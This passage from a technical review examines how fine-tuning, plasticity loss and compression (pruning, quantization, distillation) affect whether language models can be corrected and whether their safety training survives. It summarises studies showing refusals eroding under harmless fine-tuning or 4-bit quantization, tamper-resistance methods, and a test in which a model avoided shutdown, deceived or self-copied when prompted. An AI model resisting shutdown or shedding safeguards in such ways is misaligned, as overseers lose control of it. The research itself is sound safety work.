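and raise α steadily from 0 to 1 over the early part of fine-tuning. They tested this on OLMo-1B at different stages of pretraining, the model in which Springer and colleagues had found the decline. They also tried replay, which mixes a fixed share of the original kind of text into the new data throughout.

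Performance again fell as pretraining got longer with ordinary fine-tuning, but it held steady or improved with the gradual transition. On one of the two instruction datasets, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the best overall result. Replay also reduced the decline. Since the checkpoints were the same, the drop in the original experiment depended on how fine-tuning began as well as on the state of the network.

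Both methods need text like the pretraining data, which the developers of many open models don't release. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that substitutes can work. They replayed public web text while teaching Llama 3.1 8B Basque, and public instruction data while teaching it to navigate websites. Replay improved performance on the new tasks themselves, raising accuracy on Basque questions by 2% and success at web navigation by up to 4.5%. Kotha and Liang also ask developers to release checkpoints from before the learning rate falls, because these should be better starting points for later training.

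The original developer can prepare for corrections even earlier. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some data from later training stages into the pretraining of models with 135 million weights. These models kept more of what the later stages had taught them when they were fine-tuned again on something else. This protects only behaviour the developer knew in advance would be worth keeping.

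## Loss of the ability to learn during long training

The overtrained models in the fine-tuning experiments mostly learned the new material but lost older abilities. Long training can also cause a different failure, called loss of plasticity, in which a network keeps its old abilities but learns new material more slowly or less well. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new within a fixed amount of training. Researchers test for forgetting by retesting the network on old tasks, and for lost plasticity by training it on a new task and comparing its results with those of a fresh network or an earlier copy of itself.

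### Idle units, large weights and fewer directions

Psychologists noticed around 2000 that small networks can lose the ability to learn during long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that this also happens in modern networks. They trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, it had to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. They chose the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder than early ones. The network classified up to 88% of new images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and at some learning rates it did worse.

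In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. It kept training on the old kinds too, so forgetting had little effect. The earlier training helped until there were about 40 kinds, but by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in a simpler problem, recognizing handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. Three things changed as the networks got worse at learning. Up to a quarter of the units (the network's artificial neurons) died, meaning they output zero for every image. A dead unit gets no gradient, so training can't revive it. The weights also grew, which tends to slow training. And the units became more alike, so each layer's output varied in fewer independent directions.

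They measured this last change with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the layer's variation that lies in direction k. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, although the layer still has four directions on paper.

These symptoms don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made it worse without worsening any of the three symptoms.

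Dohare and colleagues' remedy was to keep resetting the units that the network used least. They scored each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the size of its outgoing weights. They periodically gave the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the reset units had no effect until training changed those zero weights. In a layer of 512 units, this replaced one unit about every 200 training steps. The resets eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-object experiment. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

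### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Most of this work used small networks and images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models of eight sizes, from 5 to 314 million weights (not counting the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, and then repeated the cycle. The longest runs went through 48 cycles.

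After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded its loss, and discarded the copy. They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when the copy learns faster. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which limits how much the model could already know about it.

At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. The area shrank by 0.5% in the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% in the largest, but it later grew in every model. The growth began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, which have 5 and 12 million weights, and after the seventh in the model with 83 million.

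These are small effects. Which language a model had just read often mattered more, since models learned Vietnamese better after English and worse after Japanese. To find when each decline began, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to test more often, use only languages with similar effects on Vietnamese, and smooth the curves. They then fitted a power law,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of 2^0.8269, or about 1.8. The formula gives these starting points:

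| Weights | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that the extrapolations agree with the fine-tuning results for OLMo, where the 1-billion-weight model got worse after more than 2 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-weight model had not yet done so. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the OLMo models mainly lost old abilities, while the Vietnamese test measures only new learning. The largest model in the table is also 22 times the size of the largest one they trained.

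The decline also occurred without abrupt changes of language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models still became worse at learning Vietnamese. Abrupt changes may worsen the decline, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when their tasks change gradually.

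The training schedule may have caused much of the fragility in OLMo, but it can't explain the loss of the ability to learn here, because the learning rate rose briefly at the start of each block and then stayed constant.

The usual symptoms of plasticity loss appeared inconsistently. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. Average weight size didn't track the decline in every model, although limiting it may still help. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that stronger weight decay can produce a model that performs worse before fine-tuning but better afterward.

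### Does a network run out of room?

The spare-capacity hypothesis predicts that small networks will lose plasticity first, and they did. Dohare and colleagues found the same with scrambled digits when they varied network width from 100 to 10,000 units per layer. The narrow networks lost the most plasticity, though even the widest lost some.

However, the language models differed in learning rate as well as size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each size, which was three times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. Higher rates move the weights further, so they may have made the small models lose the ability to learn sooner.

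In the table, the number of tokens per weight at which a model begins to decline falls by half between the smallest and the largest model tested. This also doesn't quite fit the idea that a network declines because it runs out of room to store what it learns. If each weight could absorb a fixed amount of text, the number would be the same for every model. Larger models may learn more from each token and so run out of room sooner for their size, or the decline may have little to do with how much a network has stored.

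Overcrowding doesn't seem to be the cause, because a network accumulates dead units and unused directions as it loses plasticity, and these look like spare capacity. By Cosentino's condition, such a network should have plenty of room for changes that don't affect its outputs on old inputs.

But a change must also alter the output for the new inputs, so unused directions help only if the new inputs have nonzero values along them. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and the second is zero for every old input. A developer can then change the weights that multiply the second number without affecting the output for any old input. But if the second number is zero because the unit that supplies it is dead, it will also be zero for the new inputs, and the change will have no effect.

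In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training can't escape from some of these states. Dead units are one example. Another is a pair of cloned units, which have the same incoming and the same outgoing weights. The clones give the same output and receive the same error signal, so every gradient step changes them in the same way. They stay identical, so the network can only use them as a single unit.

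To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, widened it by cloning its units, and kept training it. The wide network learned only what the small one could. In simple networks, a single training step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start the clones drifting apart. In a transformer for images, the clones also separated, but not very far. Exact clones are rare in practice, so the proof describes an extreme case that real networks only approach.

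Joudaki and colleagues also argue that training pushes networks towards such states, because representing the data in a few directions helps a network generalize to new examples of the same task. This kind of compression differs from shrinking a network or packing more into it, and it leaves many weights that have little effect. If long training reduces plasticity this way, removing those weights afterwards might do very little further harm to the network's ability to learn.

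### Pruned networks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Its training data depend on how it acts, so the data keep changing as it improves, and it needs to stay able to learn even when the task never changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

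Pruning often helps in this setting. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) trained networks to play Atari games with two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow. They trained each network normally for the first fifth of the run, then gradually deleted its smallest weights until 5% were left, and trained the sparse network for the final fifth. Wider networks pruned this way scored about 60% higher than the usual unpruned network with DQN and 50% higher with Rainbow. Widening the networks without pruning them lowered their scores.

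The pruned networks had fewer inactive units, smaller weights and a higher effective rank, the opposite of the symptoms of lost plasticity. They also stayed trainable after pruning ended. In one run of 100 million frames, Obando-Ceron and colleagues stopped pruning after 32 million, and the sparse network kept its high scores for the rest of the run.

The benefit depends on the design of the network. With an older and simpler design, pruning hardly helped DQN. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared three designs on a set of small navigation tasks that each network had to learn together. They tried gradual pruning, a method that keeps the network sparse throughout but continually moves its connections, and a method that resets inactive units without removing any weights. A score of 1 is the highest possible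 reward:

| Design | Full network | Gradual pruning | Moving connections | Resetting inactive units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Mixture of experts kept distinct | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The shared network gained most from pruning, but resetting its inactive units helped just as much. The design that already forces its parts to represent different things gained almost nothing. Pruning therefore seems to repair a fault that some networks develop in training, and other repairs can work equally well. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, pruning only the part of the system that chooses actions raised the success rate from 73% to 81%. When the part that judges those actions was pruned too, the rate was 75%.

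Pruning can also remove too many weights. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deleted random weights before training and never restored them. In networks with 109 million weights, high sparsity raised scores by up to 40% on some tasks. In networks with 4.5 million weights, low sparsity helped slightly, but high sparsity did serious harm. After losing 90% of its weights, the larger network still has about 11 million, more than twice as many as the smaller one started with.

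Ma and colleagues then reset parts of the large networks during training to test whether lost plasticity was holding them back. Resetting greatly improved the full network but did not improve the sparse one, which had apparently kept its plasticity. The small full networks had kept theirs too. In these experiments, the large full networks lost the ability to learn, whereas in the language models the small ones lost it first. Spare weights seem to protect plasticity in the language models but not in these networks.

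These experiments don't show that pruning a finished language model would help it learn better. In most of them, the network lost weights during training and could adapt to each removal. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept a pruned network's final pattern of connections, restored the original starting weights and retrained the network, it did worse than the full one. A fixed pattern isn't always a handicap, since Ma and colleagues' random patterns worked well from the start, but they used a newer design that was already better at preserving the ability to learn.

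### Critical learning periods

A network's early training may limit what it can learn later. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) took the idea from research on kittens, whose eyesight suffers permanently if one eye is covered early in life. The researchers trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for a further 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network still ended with more errors than one trained only on sharp pictures, up to three times as many. Blurring the pictures later in training did little harm.

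To see what had changed, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information, F, in the weights. If the weights shift by a small amount δ, the network's predictions change roughly in proportion to δᵀFδ, so altering or deleting a weight hardly affects the predictions if its Fisher information is low.

This quantity rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. The network was most sensitive to blur when the quantity was near its peak. Achille and colleagues describe the fall as a phase of forgetting or compression, in which the network drops redundant connections and irrelevant detail. After that, the network could no longer shift work between layers, and the middle layers, which would have processed fine detail, stayed underdeveloped.

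Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss, so when it falls, a correction should be less likely to damage old abilities. In these networks, it fell as they were losing the ability to reorganize. A network can evidently become harder to teach even as it becomes easier to change without damage, so a low forgetting score doesn't show that the network is easy to correct.

The damage is also less permanent than it looked. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the experiment and found the same drop in accuracy. In the original schedule, the learning rate shrank by 3% with every pass, so a network that switched to sharp pictures after 100 passes was learning at about a twentieth of the starting rate. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at the switch, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Achille and colleagues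 had also found critical periods with a constant learning rate, but that rate was low.

Raising the learning rate can harm a deployed model, because it moves the weights further and so causes more forgetting. This remedy also worked less well when Pawlak had blurred only some kinds of object. The network kept confusing those kinds with others, although its overall accuracy was high. A developer correcting one fault in a good model is more likely to face this kind of local problem.

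How easily a network can be corrected also depends on what has to change. When Achille and colleagues trained a network on upside-down pictures or with swapped labels, it recovered fully once they corrected the data. To correct swapped labels, a network has to change its answers but can keep the visual features it has learned. Correcting a country's capital in a language model may be similarly easy, since the model already represents what a capital is. A value could be harder to correct if the model had never learned to recognize the situations in which it applies.

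### Compressed representations in people and networks

Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, tested a similar idea in people and artificial networks. Their task required a shift to a new dimension. In such a task, someone might learn to sort objects by colour while ignoring shape, and then have to sort them by shape. They varied the length of training before the shift and found that longer training made both people and networks less flexible.

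Whitefield and Summerfield traced the networks' loss of flexibility to compression of the task's representation. A network that sorts by colour does not need shape and gradually stops representing it, so it has more to rebuild when shape begins to matter. When they added a second training goal, reconstructing the input, the networks kept more dimensions and lost less flexibility. This intervention is stronger evidence that compression causes the loss than a correlation would be. However, a network that has to reconstruct an object must represent its shape, so the added goal may have helped by preserving exactly the information the new rule required.

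Pretraining a language model is somewhat like training a network on reconstruction, because predicting varied text requires the model to retain many kinds of information. A pretrained language model may therefore be less prone to this kind of compression than a network trained on one narrow task, though long enough fine-tuning on a narrow task could still cause it.

### New languages and small corrections

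All of these tests require a network to learn a lot. The Vietnamese test used 5 billion tokens, while Kolbeinsson and colleagues taught Llama-3 8B only 50 facts at a time. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so according to the power law it should have been losing plasticity well before its release, yet fine-tuning still taught it those facts almost perfectly. It seems that a slightly slower start on a new language need not make a single fact harder to insert.

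The tests also don't show how new training affects what a network had already learned. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues discarded each copy after training it on Vietnamese and did not report how the training affected its English or Russian. Most of the reinforcement learning studies report overall scores, which combine what a network has learned with what it has kept.

Loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, may matter more to a developer who updates one model for years than to one who replaces it. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss is often severe when a network learns many tasks but may not occur when it learns only a few. Nobody has measured how many rounds of small corrections a large language model can receive before it starts to learn them less well, or whether a pruned or quantized copy would decline sooner.

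## Reversal of safety training under later fine-tuning

Developers usually make one large correction to a language model's values before releasing it. A model that has only been pretrained continues text in whatever way seems likely, even if that means helping with a crime. Safety training, a form of fine-tuning, teaches the model to refuse requests for such help. Of the corrections that researchers have studied in detail, safety training is the most similar to value editing, although most tests of it count refusals rather than measure preferences.

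Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the new data are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a theory of data compression, which means storing text in as few bits as possible. This is different from shrinking a network, and a full-size network may well compress text better than a pruned one.

### Prediction as coding

A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average code length is the training loss, apart from the choice of unit, so lowering the loss also shortens the code.

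Ji and colleagues treat a model as a code for all the data it has trained on. They consider a very large pretraining dataset, a smaller safety dataset and a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. According to their theorem, as the third dataset grows from nothing,

change per word on safety data ≈ k × change per word on pretraining data,

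up to a constant factor. Performance on each earlier dataset thus degrades in inverse proportion to its size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

Suppose there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, and later fine-tuning adds 0.0005 bits per word to the code for pretraining text. If the constant is 1, it adds 0.5 bits per word to the code for safety data. A given ten-word passage of pretraining text then becomes about 0.35% less likely, too little to notice, while a given ten-word refusal becomes 32 (2⁵) times less likely.

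The proof assumes that the probabilities of texts follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. Safety data may not fit this distribution because they contain many near-identical refusals.

The inverse proportion doesn't need this assumption. An ideal code for the first two datasets already has the shortest possible total length, so a very small change to it leaves the total almost the same. If each word of safety data takes 0.5 more bits to encode, each word of pretraining data must take about 0.0005 fewer. The ratio matches the theorem's, but the signs differ because the theorem has both datasets changing in the same direction. With the signs corrected, a model that loses its safety training gets slightly better at predicting pretraining text, which fits the idea of a return to pretraining better than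 the spring analogy does.

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model that has learned all its data together. Suppose 90% of responses to some kind of request comply in the pretraining text, and 90% refuse in the safety data. An ideal code for the pooled data would give refusal a probability of 10.08%, compared with 10% without any safety data. In practice, safety training comes after pretraining and can make a model refuse nearly always. How quickly the model loses that behaviour depends on the order of training, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which appear in the theorem.

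### Resistance and rebound

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Ji and colleagues looked for two effects, which they together call elasticity. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep its pretrained behaviour, and rebound is its quick return to that behaviour when later training opposes the correction.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" tested for resistance by fine-tuning a model on three equal parts of a dataset in turn and saving a checkpoint after each part. Each checkpoint was then trained on the other checkpoints' answers to new prompts. Training the first checkpoint on the second one's answers moves it forward, and training the second on the first one's answers moves it back. For Llama2-7B and Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. The loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three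 datasets. On safety data the gap was often small (0.273 against 0.281 for Llama2-7B) and never more than about 17%.

If training a later checkpoint on an earlier checkpoint's answers gives a lower loss than the reverse, this may only mean that the earlier answers are easier to predict. The loss on a text is the sum of the text's own unpredictability and the mismatch between the text and the model. If early checkpoints write plainer or more repetitive answers, training on those answers gives a lower loss whether or not the model resists change. The later checkpoint has also already had more fine-tuning than the earlier one. A better test would subtract the loss that the checkpoint that wrote each text has on it, or compare how much training is needed in each direction.

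The test for rebound is more convincing because it measures behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, fell faster once training reversed, and ended up lower. The faster fall is expected given the higher starting score, but the lower final score is surprising. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour again.

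The effect grew with model size in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It also grew with pretraining in TinyLlama, where later checkpoints fell faster across the three tested, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result fits the view that long training makes a correction harder to keep, though it may be another case of the sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found after longer pretraining. The size result counts against that view, since a larger model should have more spare capacity. Larger models may simply learn more from each example, including the bad ones.

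### A pull in both directions

If pretraining data pull a model back towards harmful behaviour, bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning should be easy to correct. Ji and colleagues saw signs of this when models trained on negative reviews and then on positive ones still rebounded.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested whether later fine-tuning reverses earlier changes to a model's safety. They trained some base models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others on answers that produce broad misbehaviour and then harmless ones. Both groups quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. In the second group, a few steps of harmless training removed most of the misbehaviour.

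Their explanation doesn't involve the size of the pretraining data. Let s be the share of a model's answers that are acceptable. In the simplest version of their formula, where training on one answer affects no other, each step changes s by an amount proportional to

s(1 − s) × (driving force + rebound force).

The driving force depends on the new training data. The rebound force is −sA + (1 − s)B, where A measures how concentrated the acceptable answers are and B measures how concentrated the rest are. Each is a sum of squared shares, so it is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

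| State of the model | s | A | B | Rebound force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses, always in the same words | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.89 |
| Usually refuses, in ten different ways | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Seldom refuses, in ten different ways | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.08 |

The force pushes a mostly safe model to become less safe and a mostly unsafe model to become safer. It acts only during training, and the driving force cancels it if the new data exactly match the model's own answers.

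The formula predicts that safety training on varied answers will last longer. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster than the other models when starting from the same score, even if the later training used only ordinary instructions. This is probably the study's most useful result for someone correcting a value, because varying the corrective data is easier than changing how the model was pretrained.

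Reversing a model's training also leaves traces of that training. Huang and colleagues trained a model, reversed the training until its score was back at the baseline, and then repeated the first training. The model learned faster the second time, and the longer the first stage had been, the faster it relearned. This happened with both good and bad behaviour, so a model that passes every behavioural test after a correction may still relearn its old fault quickly. They call their experiments consistency evidence because they couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

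Measurements of recovery speed can also mislead, because a superficial difference between datasets can look like a property of the network. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave more widely, and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to stop the misbehavior, and it did not return during a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could make the model misbehave again. They tested only one model and trained only LoRA weights.

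Other evidence suggests that later fine-tuning moves models back towards their pretrained behaviour in particular. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning. Its compliance rose to 18% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 13% after training on random examples, and 6% after training on examples with moderate gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples also left its outputs closest to the pretrained model's and furthest from the safety-trained model's.

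Those examples were mostly short-answer questions, which a safety-trained model would normally answer at length. Some of the return to pretraining may therefore be a return to a terser style. Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction back to the pretrained weights and found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41), and only in the last layer.

### Does shrinking a model undo its safety training?

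None of these experiments compressed a network. Several other studies have tested how much safety training survives quantization or pruning, and the result depends on the method and the number of bits.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In one widely used family of formats, storing weights in 5 bits or more changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points. With AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 quantized models, while measured text quality held steady. The quality measures are weak, however. They compare a model's text with reference answers, and the score of the worst-affected model, Llama 3.2 1B, rose by 8 points after quantization, which is unlikely to be a real improvement.

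There is cleaner evidence that compression can weaken refusals more than ability. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical exam questions fell 1.7% at 4 bits, while its refusal rate fell 17.8%. Compression can also bring back bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models, when reduced to 3 bits, gave stereotyped answers on 6 to 21% of the test items where they had shown no bias at full precision.

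Other results are smaller or mixed. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, stored Qwen3-4B in 4 bits and found that it complied with 54% of requests to deceive, up from 43%. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 15% to 19% with one 4-bit method and fell to 11% with another. With 300 prompts per test, changes of four points could be chance. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with harmful requests seemed to rise by 21 points, but 42% of the answers were repetitive nonsense, which a judge may not count as refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization left a model as trustworthy as before, or more so.

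It isn't clear why refusals disappear. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that pruning shifts the internal direction associated with refusal, whereas quantization largely preserves it, and concluded that this is why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. But in Kadadekar's quantized models the direction was almost unchanged (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in those that had stopped refusing, so preserving the direction evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

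Safety behaviour may also depend on too few parts of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed the neurons most involved in safety while training the rest of the network to perform their function. The resulting models withstood pruning much better and mostly kept their general abilities. This counts against the simplest form of the rival argument, because confining a behaviour to a few weights may make it easy to change but also makes it easy to lose.

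### Safety training after compression

A developer who has only the compressed copy needs to know whether safety training still works on it. Few studies have tested this directly. The most relevant, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and then repaired it. The repair trained the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own on the same prompts, then stored the changes in low precision too. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table gives the rates for the quantized copies, with the range across four quantization methods before repair.

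| Bits per weight | Harmful compliance before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5–41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16.9–42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 25.4–67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 36.9–82.0% | 12.4% |

At 8 and 4 bits, the correction removed almost all of the harm without lowering a score for general conversation. At 3 and 2 bits, more of the harm remained, as the main hypothesis predicts. But as with fact edits, this might reflect general damage rather than resistance to correction, and the more heavily quantized copies also had more to repair. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the same training on a damaged model at full precision, which would help separate damage from resistance.

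The figures before repair also overstate the harm from rounding, because three of the four methods fine-tune the model as part of quantization, and fine-tuning on harmless text can itself weaken refusals. With those three, most of the damage was already present at 8 bits, and going from 8 to 4 bits added less than two points.

The repair required changes to much of the network. Updating the 60% of weights that seemed most relevant to safety worked nearly as well as updating all of them, but updating only 20% left harmful compliance at 14%. The repair also restored a value that the original model had, using that model's answers as a guide. Teaching a quantized model a new value could be harder.

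For pruning, the nearest test is by Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*. They removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B, using four pruning methods in two versions each, and trained it to follow instructions either before or after the pruning:

| Measure | Full model, trained | Pruned, then trained | Trained, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 5.9 | 5.0–5.3 | 2.1–4.1 |
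| MMLU exam | 49% | 38–42% | 28–40% |
| Truthfulness | 58% | 36–42% | 30–58% |
| Toxic answers | 0.10% | 0.05–0.10% | 0.05–0.75% |

As with fact edits made by fine-tuning, training worked better after pruning than before it. The models pruned first learned to converse nearly as well as the full model and seldom produced toxic text. They did much worse on truthfulness, with the best of them scoring 16 points below the full model. They also gave more stereotyped answers than models pruned after training. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training itself caused this, since it tended to increase the same bias in their unpruned models. A pruned network may thus learn to sound like a well-behaved assistant more readily than it learns to be truthful and unbiased, although truthfulness scores also depend on knowledge, which pruning had reduced.

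Compression can even help correct a model. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that uses the quantization step to recover safety lost in earlier fine-tuning, without another training stage.

The outcome of distillation depends on the teacher and the data. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students that already refused harmful requests did so less after distillation on harmless tasks. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes distillation that was meant to make students safer, but the students failed notably more often than their teacher, which failed on 3.1% of attempts to get past its safeguards. Traits can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, an effect that *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios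 in Language Model Distillation* (2026) traces to work from 2025. A student may therefore inherit a fault that isn't visible in its training examples. These results concern what a student learns from its teacher's outputs, and they don't show whether its smaller size makes it harder to correct.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns how long a correction lasts. None of these studies gave a full model and its compressed copy the same safety training, then fine-tuned both in the same way and compared how much of that training remained, so there is no direct evidence on whether pruning, quantization or distillation makes later fine-tuning reverse safety training faster.

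### Easy correction and easy corruption

Fine-tuning works the same way whoever supplies the examples, so if a few thousand examples can teach a model to refuse, a similar number can probably teach it to stop refusing. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorized steerability, which is the builders' ability to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which is attackers' ability to get behaviour the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorized steerability, and security requires low unauthorized steerability.

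His experiment changed the instructions in the prompt instead of the weights. In 76 scenarios where a model could avoid shutdown, deceive people or copy itself, Qwen3-30B did so in 82% of cases when an instruction encouraged it and 3% when an instruction forbade it. That gap was more than twice as large as in the same model before instruction training, which made the model more obedient to other people as well as to its builders.

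Developers of models with downloadable weights want to block tampering but still be able to make corrections. One approach that Hoscilowicz describes sets the weights so that small changes either fail to alter the targeted behaviour or ruin the model's other abilities. This deliberately uses the same fragility that can make a heavily trained model hard to correct. It would also hinder the developer's own later corrections, unless the developer keeps an unprotected copy.

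*TamperBench* (2026) systematically tested current defences of this kind and found them largely unsuccessful. It also found that safety-trained models may resist tampering more or less than their base models, depending on whether they belong to the Llama-3 or the Qwen3 family. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) measures resistance as the number of training steps needed to change a model. A modest increase in that number may prevent accidental damage, for instance when a business adapts a model to its own documents, but it won't stop someone with time and money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers will have to balance removing harmful abilities against damaging useful ones.

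Compression can protect safety training from harmful fine-tuning in at least one case. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on harmful examples and then storing the difference from the original weights at one bit per weight. Harmfulness scores stayed below 2 with the compressed difference but rose to 4 with the uncompressed one. A correction stored the same way might also lose some of its effect.

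The two kinds of steerability are easier to separate when the unwanted behaviour depends on knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so later fine-tuning has no hidden ability to restore. The paper contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, which often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Filtering seems less suited to values, because a model has to know what deception is to avoid it, and that knowledge is enough for someone to train it to deceive.

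According to Hoscilowicz, the only widely used way to let a model's developer correct it while preventing others from doing so is to withhold the weights and let people use the model over the internet. That option isn't available for a compressed model that runs on a user's phone or laptop. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public, so a developer who corrects it later has to rely on each user to install the new version.

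## Networks trained to be sparse or modular

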